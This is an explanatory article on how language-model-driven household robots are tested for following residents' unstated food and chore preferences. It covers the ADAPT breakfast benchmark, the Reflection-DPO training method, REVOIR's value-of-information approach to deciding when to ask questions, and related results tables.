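# Preference adherence in household robots: stated rules, personal habits and long tasks

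## What counts as respecting a resident's preferences

In research on household robots, preference adherence is the degree to which a robot does a chore the way the people in the home like it done. This is separate from whether the robot finishes the chore. For example, a robot can cook breakfast with milk that the person eating it avoids, and a test that checks only whether breakfast was cooked will count the run as a success.

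Roboticists have long worked on personal tastes, mostly in narrow jobs such as putting objects away (TidyBot is a well-known example). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, widened the problem because they can turn a loose request into plausible steps for almost any chore. But the steps tend to be generic, and residents rarely put their tastes into words. Researchers have therefore built tests, mostly in simulated homes, that score how the robot did the chore as well as whether it did it.

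### One breakfast, three scores

In this example, a woman who lives with her elderly father tells the robot to prepare an omelet. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) sets this task in a benchmark of simulated breakfasts, and the tastes below follow its lists for invented residents. The household has one standing rule, to serve the elders first. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave this rule to a robot in a simulated family celebrating the Korean New Year. The rest of the example is made up.

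Five of the daughter's preferences apply to this breakfast, and she mentions none of them. The robot beats the eggs with whole milk, adds pepper and garlic powder, and cooks them in olive oil. It cuts the omelet in two, serves the father, serves the daughter, and then brings two glasses of water.

| Requirement | What the robot did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: an omelet | Cooked and served one | Done |
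| House rule: elders first | Served the father before the daughter | Kept |
| Preference: non-dairy milk | Used whole dairy milk | Violated |
| Preference: olive oil | Cooked in olive oil | Respected |
| Preference: at least two spices | Used pepper and garlic powder | Respected |
| Preference: toast on the side | Made none | Violated |
| Preference: drinks before food | Brought the water last | Violated |

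The same run passes on the goal, passes on the rule, and gets two out of five, or 40 percent, on preferences.

Even the 40 percent is too generous, because the robot knew nothing about the daughter and may have used olive oil only because the bottle stood next to the stove. Some preferences coincide with what any cook would do, so an agent with no information about the resident will usually score above zero. A test needs to include such an agent to show how much of a score comes from knowing the resident.

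The scoring rule also affects the result. If every preference must be met, this breakfast scores zero. A percentage gives partial credit, but it treats the milk and the toast as equally important, which is wrong if dairy makes the daughter ill. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by separating preferences from constraints such as allergies and religious diets. The score also depends on which preferences apply. If the robot had brought no water, a scorer could reasonably say that the preference about the order of drinks and food didn't apply. The robot would then have met two out of four preferences, or 50 percent, and gained ten points by doing less. Patel and colleagues partly prevent this by counting the related preferences as violated when the robot skips something the instruction named. As a result, their preference score also reflects plain failures to do the task.

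Some preferences can't be checked from the end result of a task. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores long household tasks by comparing the final state of the objects with a checklist. This works for a tidy desk, but it could not show whether the water came before the omelet, because the table looks the same either way. Scoring the order requires a log of the run.

### Goals, rules, preferences and habits

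A goal is whatever the instruction names, here an omelet, and goal completion means that the robot did it, in whatever manner.

A house rule is a standing requirement that somebody has given the robot in words. Kim and colleagues distinguish rules from preferences by whom they cover, with a rule applying to everyone who meets its conditions. "No dairy in this kitchen" is a rule. "I take oat milk in my eggs" is a preference, even if a resident says it aloud every morning. The robot must still do the task while keeping the rule. For example, one of their rules forbids the use of speakers between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. If a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. Refusing the request counts as a failure, as does breaking the rule.

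A preference is one resident's wish about how to do a task where the instruction leaves a choice open. It can concern an ingredient, a tool, a place or the order of steps.

A habit, or routine, is something a resident does regularly, so it takes repeated observations to identify one. Kim and colleagues require at least two observations before something counts as a routine, and they fail a robot that treats a single observation as a habit. If the daughter drank wine once at ten in the evening, the robot has learned little beyond what she did that evening.

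Experimenters use the word "routine" for different things. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, test whether an agent can reproduce a resident's "remote work setup" from memory, but the agent has already carried out that arrangement once under an instruction that described it in full. Remembering a routine after one clear explanation is a different skill from noticing it unaided. A habit also doesn't have to express a preference. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulate a resident who falls ill and tends to leave a glass on the bedroom nightstand. A robot that has learned this pattern will find the glass sooner, but the resident may not care where the glass stands. Their test therefore measures how well the robot predicts habits rather than how well it adheres to preferences.

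### Being told, asking and inferring

An agent can learn a preference in three ways, and the simplest is for someone to tell it. For example, the daughter may have mentioned oat milk last Tuesday, and the robot has to remember that on Thursday. Experimenters can also tell the model the resident's preferences before the run begins, which is called an oracle condition, to find out how well it acts when it already knows them.

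The agent can also ask, and what it learns that way is an elicited preference. One question takes little effort to answer, but many become tiresome. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats asking as a trade-off between the user's effort in answering and how much the answer is likely to improve the result. It also allows for users who correct the assistant after it has acted, which can make a question unnecessary. A correction can fix an omission, such as missing toast, but not a mistake that can't be undone, such as adding dairy to the eggs.

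Otherwise the preference is an inferred one, which the agent has to work out from what the resident has done or said before. *Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, tests whether agents can do this, on the grounds that people show such choices in what they do and seldom state them. But behavior can have more than one explanation. If the daughter poured oat milk on three mornings, she may like it, or she may have run out of the other kind. More mornings make the second explanation less likely without ruling it out.

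Most of these tests replace the real person with a simulated resident, a language model given a written character and a set of preferences. It answers the robot's questions and reacts to what the robot does, which lets researchers run hundreds of breakfast trials under the same conditions. A simulated resident is also unusually easy to consult, because its preferences are listed before the robot asks. Xu and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they choose. If so, a real person may have no settled preference about spices until cooking begins, and a test with a simulated resident will make asking look more reliable than it is.

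### How a language model runs a robot

A language model takes in text and produces text, and a vision-language model also takes in pictures. Neither can physically act on its own, so other software has to describe the situation to the model and turn its reply into a command for the robot.

The omelet task goes roughly like this. The model receives the task, a description of the house and a list of possible actions. It replies with one action, such as looking for eggs. The simulator carries out the action and returns an observation, such as that there is a carton of twelve eggs in the fridge. The model then reads the record of the run, which now includes that observation, and picks its next action. If it tries to heat a pan that is not on the stove, it gets an error message and has to try something else. The run ends when the model declares the task done or runs out of time or commands. One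 such scored run is called an episode.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the observations, memory and tools, and converts the model's output into robot commands. Small decisions in its design have large consequences. In the harness that Kim and colleagues built, the robot speaks only when the model calls a speaking tool. Any other text counts as a private note, so the resident never hears a question the model writes there.

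The harness also handles most of the robot's memory. Within an episode the model can reread the record of the run, but it carries nothing over to the next day unless software stores the information and adds it to the model's input. Kim and colleagues use a separate language model to extract lasting facts from earlier days, which the robot can then search during an episode. Wang and Srivastava compare written summaries with the raw history of what the robot saw. Other harnesses divide decisions among several components. Zhu and colleagues use one component to plan, another to translate the plan into actions and a third to watch for errors. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and the same model may score differently in another harness.

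These tests mostly measure high-level decisions, such as which milk or pan to use and who gets the first plate. They simplify motor control or leave it out. The breakfast tasks of Patel and colleagues take place entirely in text, where pouring milk succeeds if the carton exists and contains milk. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* gives the agent perfect perception and ready-made movement skills. This is a sensible way to separate the choice of milk from the skill of pouring it, but a high score is no evidence that a physical robot could lift an omelet out of the pan without breaking it.

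### Where adherence can fail

Suppose the daughter finds dairy milk in her eggs. At least five things could have gone wrong, and they need different fixes, so the same questions are worth asking about every experiment.

A robot may fail to follow a preference because it never learned it. It may not have asked the resident, may have asked only about fillings, or may never have seen her cook. An oracle condition, in which the model is given the preferences directly, helps test for this. If adherence rises sharply, the problem was getting the information, and any remaining failures must have another cause. The comparison is slightly crude, because a neat list also saves the robot from having to search its memory.

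A robot that has learned a preference may still fail to retrieve it when it is needed. The remark about oat milk may be stored among hundreds of others, and a search for "omelet" may not find it. Some experiments deliberately rule out this problem. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* always includes the relevant memory among those it gives the agent in its main tests, so failures there cannot be due to retrieval. Xu and colleagues supply the relevant demonstrations directly and acknowledge that a robot in a real home would have to find them first.

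A robot can retrieve a resident's preference and still not follow it. For example, the model's input may include a note that the resident prefers oat milk, yet the model may choose whole milk, perhaps because most omelet recipes call for it. To detect this, experimenters have to know exactly what was in the model's input when it chose.

Respecting a preference means following it throughout the task. A robot might use oat milk in the first omelet, as the resident prefers, but dairy milk in the second, forty steps later. Task length therefore matters, as does whether anyone checks the middle of the run. The chores used by Zhu and colleagues have about nine goals each and often take agents more than 2,000 steps, but they involve no personal preferences. Patel and colleagues point out that checking halfway can mislead, because a preference for leaving something out looks satisfied until the robot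 adds it. For example, a robot that has not started cooking appears to respect a preference for no butter.

The robot's information may also be out of date. The daughter, for example, may have gone back to dairy in the spring. In the households Wang and Srivastava describe, nobody tells the robot that the resident is ill, so it has to infer the change from where things turn up. The old routine later returns, so a robot that overwrote it has lost information it needs. A test has to include such changes to reveal this failure.

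Robots can fail to follow house rules at the same points, but the rules are often easier to follow. In the harness of Kim and colleagues, the prompt that opens every episode includes the household rules, while the robot has to search a memory for a resident's personal preferences. The robot therefore always has the rule about elders in its prompt, but it can easily fail to retrieve the preference for oat milk. If it keeps the rule and misses the preference, some of the difference may come from where the experimenters put the two pieces of information. A fair comparison of rules with preferences or habits would have to put both in the same place.

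## ADAPT: making breakfast for someone whose tastes are not stated

ADAPT, a benchmark of simulated breakfasts by Patel and colleagues, helps separate some of these failures by having the same model cook the same breakfast with different amounts of information about the resident. One version of the robot can't ask anything, another has to ask before every action, and a third has the resident's full list of preferences from the start. Comparing their scores shows roughly how much a robot loses by not asking, how much by not using the answers, and how much by failing to make the breakfast when it knows what the resident wants.

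### Eight breakfasts and sixteen residents

The eight tasks are eggs, an omelet, cereal, a yogurt parfait, toast and coffee, tea and eggs, cereal and coffee, and tea and toast. Sixteen invented residents, or personas, each have between 10 and 19 preferences, with an average of 14.25. Only about 5.5 of a persona's preferences apply to a typical task, since a taste for plain yogurt, for example, doesn't affect an omelet.

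No single way of cooking suits all sixteen residents. One resident, Ron, wants the milk in the bowl before the cereal, while another wants the cereal in first to help prevent spills. One is vegan and another accepts only full-fat dairy milk. Several want their drinks before the food and two want them after. Some preferences also depend on the kitchen, such as wanting coffee from the espresso machine if there is one and pour-over coffee if there isn't.

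The robot starts with a map of the rooms, furniture and appliances, but it has to search the cupboards to find out what is in them. At each step the model chooses one of 82 verbs, such as "chop" or "pour", and names the things it applies to. Patel and colleagues restrict the output so that the model can't name an object that doesn't exist, but this still leaves nearly 60,000 valid actions at any moment. For many actions the model also makes up a name for the result, such as mixing the contents of a bowl "to get" cake batter, and this freedom causes problems.

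Asking a question is one more action for the robot. The simulated resident has a full inventory of the house and the list of preferences, and it replies in a sentence or so. It is instructed to answer questions about taste, but to tell the robot to search if the robot asks where something is. If the resident has no strong view, it picks an option and adds that it is usually flexible. It doesn't speak unprompted, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note in their account of the benchmark, so it won't complain if the robot pours the wrong milk.

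The robot's prompt instructs the model to do the task the way the user prefers, to think creatively about toppings and sides, and to ask when it has no relevant information. If a model still asks very little, the prompt is unlikely to be the reason.

### How a breakfast gets its score

Patel and colleagues wrote a function by hand for each preference, which checks the run and returns a verdict. If p+ is the number of applicable preferences that the robot satisfied and p− is the number it violated, then the preference satisfaction rate is

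p+ / (p+ + p−)

Writing such functions is easy for some preferences and hard for others. The record of the robot's actions shows whether the milk went in before the cereal, but one resident prefers "simple dishes rather than fancy ones", and someone has to define "fancy" before a function can check that. The lists also contain near-duplicates. Ron's has two entries for vegetables with his eggs and two for fresh herbs on savory food. If the functions check every entry, a robot that adds a pepper and some parsley to his omelet satisfies four preferences with two ingredients.

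A more serious weakness is that skipping part of the task counts as violating every preference about that part. The rate therefore combines failures to complete the task with failures to follow preferences.

If the resident who avoids gluten and lactose orders tea and toast, seven preferences on the list apply: gluten-free bread, no spreads, no butter, hot tea, no milk or sugar in the tea, drinks before food, and breakfast in the kitchen or dining area. A robot that makes the toast correctly and serves it in the kitchen but forgets the tea fails both tea preferences and the one about serving drinks first, so it scores four out of seven, or 57 percent. A robot that serves the same toast and then brings sweet iced tea violates the same three preferences and gets the same score. The first robot needs to keep better track of its task, while the second needs to find out or remember how the resident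 takes tea. Reporting goal completion alongside the rate would distinguish the two cases.

### What the robot gains by asking

All the versions run on Llama 3.1-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The baseline can ask questions at any time. ReAct, a common prompting method, has the model write a thought before each action. The "teacher" is the oracle condition and doesn't need to ask. Patel and colleagues also trained two versions. For one, they applied the method of *STaR-GATE* (2024) by training the model on the top third of its own runs, ranked by how many preferences each satisfied. The other uses their own method, Reflection-DPO.

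ADAPT uses twelve residents for training and holds out four for testing, rotating the groups so that each resident is held out in turn. "Seen" residents are those the models were trained on. The test kitchens are new for both seen and unseen residents.

| Version | Questions per run (seen) | Preference satisfaction, seen residents | Preference satisfaction, unseen residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
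| Baseline | 2.3 | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| ReAct | 2.3 | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| *STaR-GATE* | 2.0 | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| Reflection-DPO | 9.8 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always asks | 22.2 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Teacher (oracle) | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

The robot that never asks questions cooks an ordinary breakfast, which satisfies 27.5 percent of seen residents' preferences, or roughly one and a half out of about 5.5. The baseline satisfies about two and the teacher about three and a half.

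Having the model write down its thoughts, as ReAct does, makes little difference. ReAct scores 1.4 points above the baseline, a gap small enough to be chance, and asks no more questions than the baseline does. Training on the best runs doesn't help either, perhaps because a model that rarely asks useful questions produces few examples of them to learn from, even in its best runs.

A sample run shows how a model can waste the few questions it asks. The task is to make an omelet. The model first asks about fillings, and the resident wants cheese. The model then asks what kind, is told that mozzarella would be good, and goes to look for eggs. None of the sixteen lists mentions mozzarella, so the second answer probably couldn't affect the score. By then the model has asked about as many questions as the baseline does in a whole run, and it has no information about milk, spices, side dishes or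 where the resident likes to eat.

According to Patel and colleagues, the untrained versions tend to ask general questions at the start and later ask mainly when they come across several kinds of the same item, such as milk. This is a poor way to find out whether someone wants toast on the side, because a robot making an omelet may never come across the bread and so have no prompt to ask.

### Not asking, not using answers, not executing

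For seen residents, the score rises from 27.5 to 52.1 percent, a gain of 24.6 points, when the robot has to ask before every action. The teacher, which has full knowledge of the resident's tastes, scores 65.5 percent. That is 13.4 points above the robot that always asks and 34.5 points below a perfect score.

The division is a little different for the baseline, because its 2.3 questions already earn 7.2 of the 24.6 points available from asking. It falls 65.3 points short of a perfect score. Of these, 17.4 are lost by not asking enough, 13.4 are the gap between asking constantly and already knowing the preferences, and 34.5, more than half, would be lost even if the baseline knew everything about the resident. Adding the losses this way is a simplification, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that robots mainly need to ask more.

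The 13.4-point gap is the hardest to interpret. It comes partly from answers that the robot heard and didn't use, and Patel and colleagues list poor adherence to elicited preferences among the reasons that existing models do badly. But it also comes from preferences that the robot never learned, despite asking 22 questions. Patel and colleagues found that the version that always asks gets sidetracked into questions such as whether the stove is on medium heat, which it could have checked itself. Better questions would close part of this gap, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later reached 58.8 percent for seen residents and 56.0 percent for unseen ones with the same model and about two questions per run. The teacher also has an easier job because it works from a tidy list. Counting the preferences that a resident stated and the robot then violated would measure unused answers directly.

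The 34.5 points come from the oracle condition, in which the teacher has access to the resident's preferences, so a lack of that information can't explain them. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, the teacher fetches the butter and toasts the bread but never butters the toast. Patel and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the length of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues study the same problem in chores that don't involve personal preferences.

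They also blame the model's freedom to name the results of its actions. For example, a model might toast a slice of bread and call the result "buttered toast". That name then appears in the record of the run, and the model may conclude that it has already buttered the toast. A physical kitchen doesn't have this problem in the same form, so the simulation may account for part of the loss.

Part of the 34.5-point shortfall may also be unavoidable. The fridge in a sample kitchen holds American cheese and mozzarella, but one of the residents wants vegan cheese in their eggs. Unless the checking function drops a preference when the ingredient is missing, no robot could satisfy that resident in that kitchen.

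### Training a model to ask

Reflection-DPO is an attempt to teach the model which questions to ask by comparing what it does with what the teacher would have done. The model in training is called the student. The teacher is a language model that also has the resident's preferences. The training data come from 192 runs, sixteen with each of twelve residents, and the procedure goes like this:

1. The student makes breakfast for a simulated resident without knowing their preferences.
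2. At each step, the teacher reads the same record of the run and picks the action it would take.
3. If the teacher's action differs, the student reads that action and the reason for it, and writes a question that could have led it to do the same.
4. The simulated resident answers the question.
5. Patel and colleagues check whether the question and answer make the teacher's action more probable in the student's eyes.

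The check is possible because a language model assigns a probability to any text it might produce next. If the probability of the teacher's action rises by more than a set threshold, asking the question has provided information the student lacked, and the student should learn to ask it.

In one possible run, Ron has ordered cereal and coffee. The student has found three boxes of cereal and is about to ask which one he wants. The teacher would turn on the coffee machine, because Ron likes to have his coffee while he waits for his food. The student might then propose asking whether he wants his coffee first. If his answer makes turning on the machine more probable, that question goes into the training data as the better action and the cereal question as the worse one. The method can therefore teach a model to replace one question with another, as well as to ask more questions.

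When the question doesn't help, the student should learn the teacher's action itself, provided that it isn't too far from what the student would do. Patel and colleagues subtract the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action from the probability it assigns to its own, and they accept the teacher's action if the difference is below another threshold. If the difference is too large, they discard the example, since the student evidently lacked information that the question failed to obtain. They also choose the teacher's action whenever the student assigns it a higher probability than its own. This can happen because the student builds its output piece by piece and doesn't always arrive at the most probable whole.

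This produces about 5,000 examples. The better action is a question in about 37 percent of them and the teacher's action in 48 percent. In the rest, the student's action was already fine. The final step is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard training method in which "preference" means a preference between two outputs, not the user's taste in food. DPO makes the better action in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, while keeping the model close to its original state.

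The trained model asks nearly ten questions per run and satisfies 44.1 percent of preferences for seen residents and 42.9 percent for unseen ones. The small difference is a good sign, since the aim is to learn how to find out about people rather than to memorize twelve of them. For seen residents, the model scores 9.4 points above the baseline, which closes a little under a third of the gap between the baseline and the teacher.

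Reflection-DPO also asks better questions. It often starts with an open question, such as whether the resident wants any toppings on the cereal, then follows up on the answer by asking what kind of nuts. It asks more questions when more preferences apply, whereas the baselines ask roughly the same number regardless. Patel and colleagues also tracked when in a run each version satisfied the preferences it eventually met. Reflection-DPO starts slowly because it explores the kitchen first, but it continues to improve late in the run, when the versions that ask only two or three questions are tapering off. The teacher and the version that always asks also improve steadily until the end.

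Two further experiments each remove one part of the method. One removes the reflection step, so the student only learns to copy the teacher's actions, and its score for seen residents falls to 17.5 percent. Patel and colleagues attribute the drop to the teacher never asking questions, which teaches the student to ask only about one per run. That can't be the full explanation, because the untrained model gets 27.5 percent without asking any. Another likely cause is that the teacher acts on information the student can't see. For example, a student that copies the teacher's choice of almond milk without knowing that the resident is vegan may learn to choose almond milk for every resident.

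Without DPO, the student learns by supervised training, directly imitating the same chosen actions. It then scores 35.3 percent, about the same as the baseline, and asks only 2.9 questions. Patel and colleagues think it overfits, learning a small set of examples too closely, and that DPO prevents this by keeping the model near its starting point. This is plausible, but supervised training also leaves out the rejected actions, so the experiment can't show whether the student benefited more from staying near its starting point or from learning from the rejected actions.

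### Limits of the breakfast test

Every task in ADAPT involves making breakfast, so a model can do well by learning a standard set of questions about milk, toppings, side dishes and hot or iced drinks. These questions will be useful for most of the sixteen residents, including those not seen in training. The result for unseen residents is therefore good evidence that the training carries over to new people, but weak evidence that the model would ask useful questions before other chores, such as laundry.

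The model is also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may well leave the toast unbuttered less often, which would shrink the largest of the three losses and make knowledge of the resident matter more. The higher scores from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't show whether this is true, because they used the same 2024 model to keep their results comparable. The division of losses applies to Llama 3.1-70B in this simulation and could be quite different for a current system.

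The score does not penalize questions. The version that always asks uses about twelve more questions than Reflection-DPO and raises satisfaction by 8 points, which is less than half a preference per breakfast. Few people would accept that trade, yet the version that always asks ranks higher. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method asks more than it needs to, and they suggest adding a penalty. The ranking would depend heavily on the size of that penalty, since a large enough one would put the baseline ahead of both.

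The robot also remembers nothing between visits. If it learns on Monday that Ron wants his coffee first, its prompt on Tuesday still states that it has no prior information about him. The robot is instructed to ask general questions whose answers will be useful for future breakfasts, but the test includes no future breakfasts. This makes asking look less valuable than it could be, because the answer to one question about milk might be useful for a month of mornings. The test also can't show whether the robot would fail to remember the answer.

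## REVOIR: deciding when a question is worth asking

REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, weighs the value of each question against the burden it places on the resident, which ADAPT's own score does not include. A question's value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do the task once it has the answer. If every possible answer would lead to the same breakfast, the question has no value, however much it reveals about the resident.

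### How the method decides

REVOIR treats helping someone as an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The resident and the robot share one reward, which depends on what the resident wants, and only the resident knows what that is. The robot therefore does best by finding out, as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

A language model first writes several guesses about what the resident wants. It scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the scores become weights. To value a possible question, the model assumes one guess is true, answers as that resident would, and updates the weights as if the answer were real. It then estimates how well the robot could do with the new weights. It repeats this for the other guesses and averages the estimates, counting likelier guesses more. The resident hears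 only the questions the robot decides to ask.

Let b(θ) be the weight on the guess that the resident wants θ, G(a, θ) the reward for action a if that guess is right, and C the cost to the resident. The expected reward for acting at once is

R(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) G(a, θ) − C(a) ]

The value of asking is what the robot can expect to earn by acting after the answer, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply:

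value of asking = E[ value of acting on b′ ] − C(question) − C(answer)

Here b′ is the set of weights after the answer, and E is the average over simulated answers. If the task ends when the robot acts, the value of acting is simply R(b). If the resident can correct the robot and let it try again, acting also brings in information:

value of acting = R(b) + E[ R(b′) − C(correction) ]

The second term is zero whenever the resident accepts what the robot did. The robot asks a question when the value of asking is higher than the value of acting.

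This calculation accounts for only the next question, a limitation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. It can therefore undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to another, such as asking whether the resident wants toast before asking which of four kinds of bread to use.

### A worked example with milk

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that non-dairy milk is right and a 30 percent chance that dairy is. The right milk scores 1, the wrong milk scores 0, and asking a question and getting the answer subtracts 0.1. Acting now has an expected score of 0.7. Asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the robot will then know which milk to use, so it should ask. If the chances are 95 and 5 percent, acting has an expected score of 0.95, so the robot should act without asking. The two options score the same when the robot is 90 percent sure which milk is right.

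Now suppose the resident can undo a wrong choice with a correction that carries a penalty of 0.2. At 70/30, acting yields 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, which beats asking. With only two kinds of milk, asking can never beat acting under these penalties, because the robot's better guess is wrong at most half the time. With three equally likely kinds, acting yields about 0.87, so the robot should ask.

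This applies only to mistakes that a correction can fix. Milk can't be taken out of beaten eggs, so a robot making an omelet again has to compare 0.7 with 0.9.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested corrections only on question answering. They used CondAmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible readings, such as who played Santa in a film with several versions. A simulated user has one reading in mind, and a language model grades the answer from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1-8B, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions when the user could correct its answers, at every cost setting they tried. Most of the other methods asked more.

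They also tried a user who answered one question in five with an unhelpful reply such as "I don't remember exactly." In the milk example, this lowers the value of asking from 0.9 to 0.84, still well above 0.7. REVOIR's simulated users never gave such replies, but it still gave the most accurate answers when the task ended with its first answer.

### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

A common alternative is to ask whichever question most reduces the agent's uncertainty about the user. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

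H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

The expected information gain of a question is the average drop in entropy from its answer. With a 70/30 split between two kinds of milk, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and a clear answer removes all of it. But if the kitchen contains only oat milk, the answer can't change the breakfast, and the question wastes the resident's time. A more serious mistake is to delay a question about safety. A 2 percent chance of a nut allergy has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so an agent that maximizes information gain would ask about the milk first.

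Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method, REVOIR. If the reward is the logarithm of the weight on the correct guess, and asking carries no penalty, the robot is rewarded only for being certain, and REVOIR picks the same questions as an information-gain agent.

They compared REVOIR with the information-gain version on CondAmbigQA, with costs included in both. Using Llama 3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best score of 0.553 with 5.6 questions. The information-gain version peaked at 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and asked up to nine at looser cost settings without improving. When users could make corrections, information gain had a slightly higher best score, 0.577 against 0.569, but it took 6.9 questions and corrections in total, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. The evidence that REVOIR saves questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces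 better answers. They did not run the information-gain version in ADAPT, so there is no such comparison for household tasks.

### Two questions per breakfast

To use REVOIR in ADAPT, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues split each breakfast into a stage for questions and a stage for cooking. The robot can't ask anything once it starts to cook, which puts it at a disadvantage against robots that can ask mid-task, for example when they find three kinds of cereal. Llama 3.1-70B plays the simulated resident and runs every part of REVOIR. For the other versions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues copied the scores that Patel and colleagues had obtained with the same model. The comparison therefore partly reflects differences between the two harnesses, which use different prompts and order the work differently.

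REVOIR tests two ways of representing the robot's guesses about a resident. In the first, the robot keeps six guesses, each a complete profile of the resident. In the second, it lists sixteen separate preferences, such as "avoids dairy", and gives each its own probability. REVOIR tests both versions with and without the full preference lists of the twelve seen residents as examples.

| Form of the guesses | Examples in the prompt | Questions per run | Satisfaction, seen residents | Satisfaction, unseen residents |
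|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete profiles | No | 2.0–2.3 | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| Separate preferences | No | 2.0–2.2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Complete profiles | Yes | 2.4 | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Separate preferences | Yes | 2.0–2.1 | 58.8% | 56.0% |

The best version of REVOIR scores 56 to 59 percent, 13 to 15 points higher than Reflection-DPO. It asks about a fifth as many questions and requires no training.

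REVOIR needs no training, but its best version uses complete lists of twelve people's tastes as examples. For seen residents, one of those lists belongs to the person the robot is serving, so part of the task is to recognize which one. The 56.0 percent for unseen residents is a better guide to how the robot would do with a stranger, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the four groups of test residents. Without any examples, the figure is 49.5 percent, still ahead of Reflection-DPO.

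The formula for asking also doesn't explain all of REVOIR's gains. With complete profiles and no examples, REVOIR uses the same formula but does no better than the untrained baseline, which scored about 34 percent. This is probably because a profile can be right about milk and wrong about toast, but the robot has to raise or lower the weight of the whole profile. With separate probabilities, an answer about milk changes only the guess about milk.

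REVOIR asks about two questions per breakfast, roughly as many as the baseline, yet without examples its preference satisfaction is 15 to 17 points higher. Better questions probably explain some of this. But the prompt that produces the sixteen preferences also tells the model to consider seasoning, side dishes, drinks and serving style, and the robot has the resulting list when it cooks. It might add toast without asking because the list makes toast seem likely. Testing a version that writes the list but asks no questions would separate these explanations, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report no such test.

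The setup also makes the resident easier to predict than a real person would be. REVOIR predicts the resident's answers using the same model that simulates the resident, with almost the same instructions and only the true preferences left out.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether a model would make the same trade-off without REVOIR if it reasoned for longer. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on CondAmbigQA at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before replying. The model used ordinary ReAct prompting and could ask up to ten questions. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few, and its answers improved only a little and not consistently. They found similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku asked few questions at any setting.

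They conclude that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether a question would help. This fits the counts, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the prompt instructed the model to ask only if a clarification would help substantially, and a model that reasons for longer may apply that instruction more strictly.

Asking less can also be sensible in this test. For the question about Santa, Gemini listed the actors from several versions of the film. This covers most readings without bothering the user, and the grader does not deduct points for length. When Gemini used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions. A robot making an omelet can't cover several readings at once, because it has to choose one milk before it beats the eggs.

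It's unclear whether the finding carries over to household tasks. The ADAPT experiments used only Llama 3.1-70B and did not vary reasoning effort, and all three models that showed the trend are small.

### Asking today about a later task

REVOIR values a question by how much it helps with the current task, but some of the most useful things to know about a resident matter only in later tasks. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about them anyway. Its agents are digital assistants that handle travel, shopping, reservations, messages, calendars and files, so the results apply to household robots only by analogy.

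The benchmark has 20 invented users with 284 "standing rules" between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. These are closer to preferences than to house rules, because the user never volunteers them. Wu and colleagues kept only rules that go against what a helpful agent would do by default. They also built a later test for each rule and checked that a model usually passed it with the rule and failed without it.

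Each simulated user first has about 28 everyday sessions with the agent, which were written without reference to the user's hidden rules. The agent can ask questions during these sessions. If a question matches a hidden rule, the user gives a prepared answer; otherwise, the user replies that they have no strong preference. The user then goes offline, and the agent faces about 14 new tasks with the earlier transcripts in its prompt. Only its first relevant decision counts. For example, if a hidden rule is to avoid crowds, an agent that never asked about them might accept an invitation to a packed event.

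Each agent has four versions. The default version gets no instructions about asking. The prompted version may ask about standing rules and is reminded to weigh the user's patience against future mistakes. The always-ask version has to ask one such question per session. The oracle version skips the sessions and receives the relevant rule. Wu and colleagues ran eight models, and four are listed here with the share of later tasks they got right.

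| Model | Default | Prompted | Always ask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |

Across all eight, the oracle scores 62 to 77 points above the default. The better of the two asking versions recovers at most 15.5 percent of that gap. Unlike in ADAPT, where even the oracle failed about a third of the preferences, the models here mostly act correctly when they know the preferences. The problem is that they don't find them out.

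Most models rarely ask questions even when allowed to. Six of the eight asked at most 0.14 questions per session, and GPT-5.4 asked only about 0.01, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 0.80. Wu and colleagues set reasoning to high wherever the provider offered levels, so high effort evidently doesn't prevent a model from asking.

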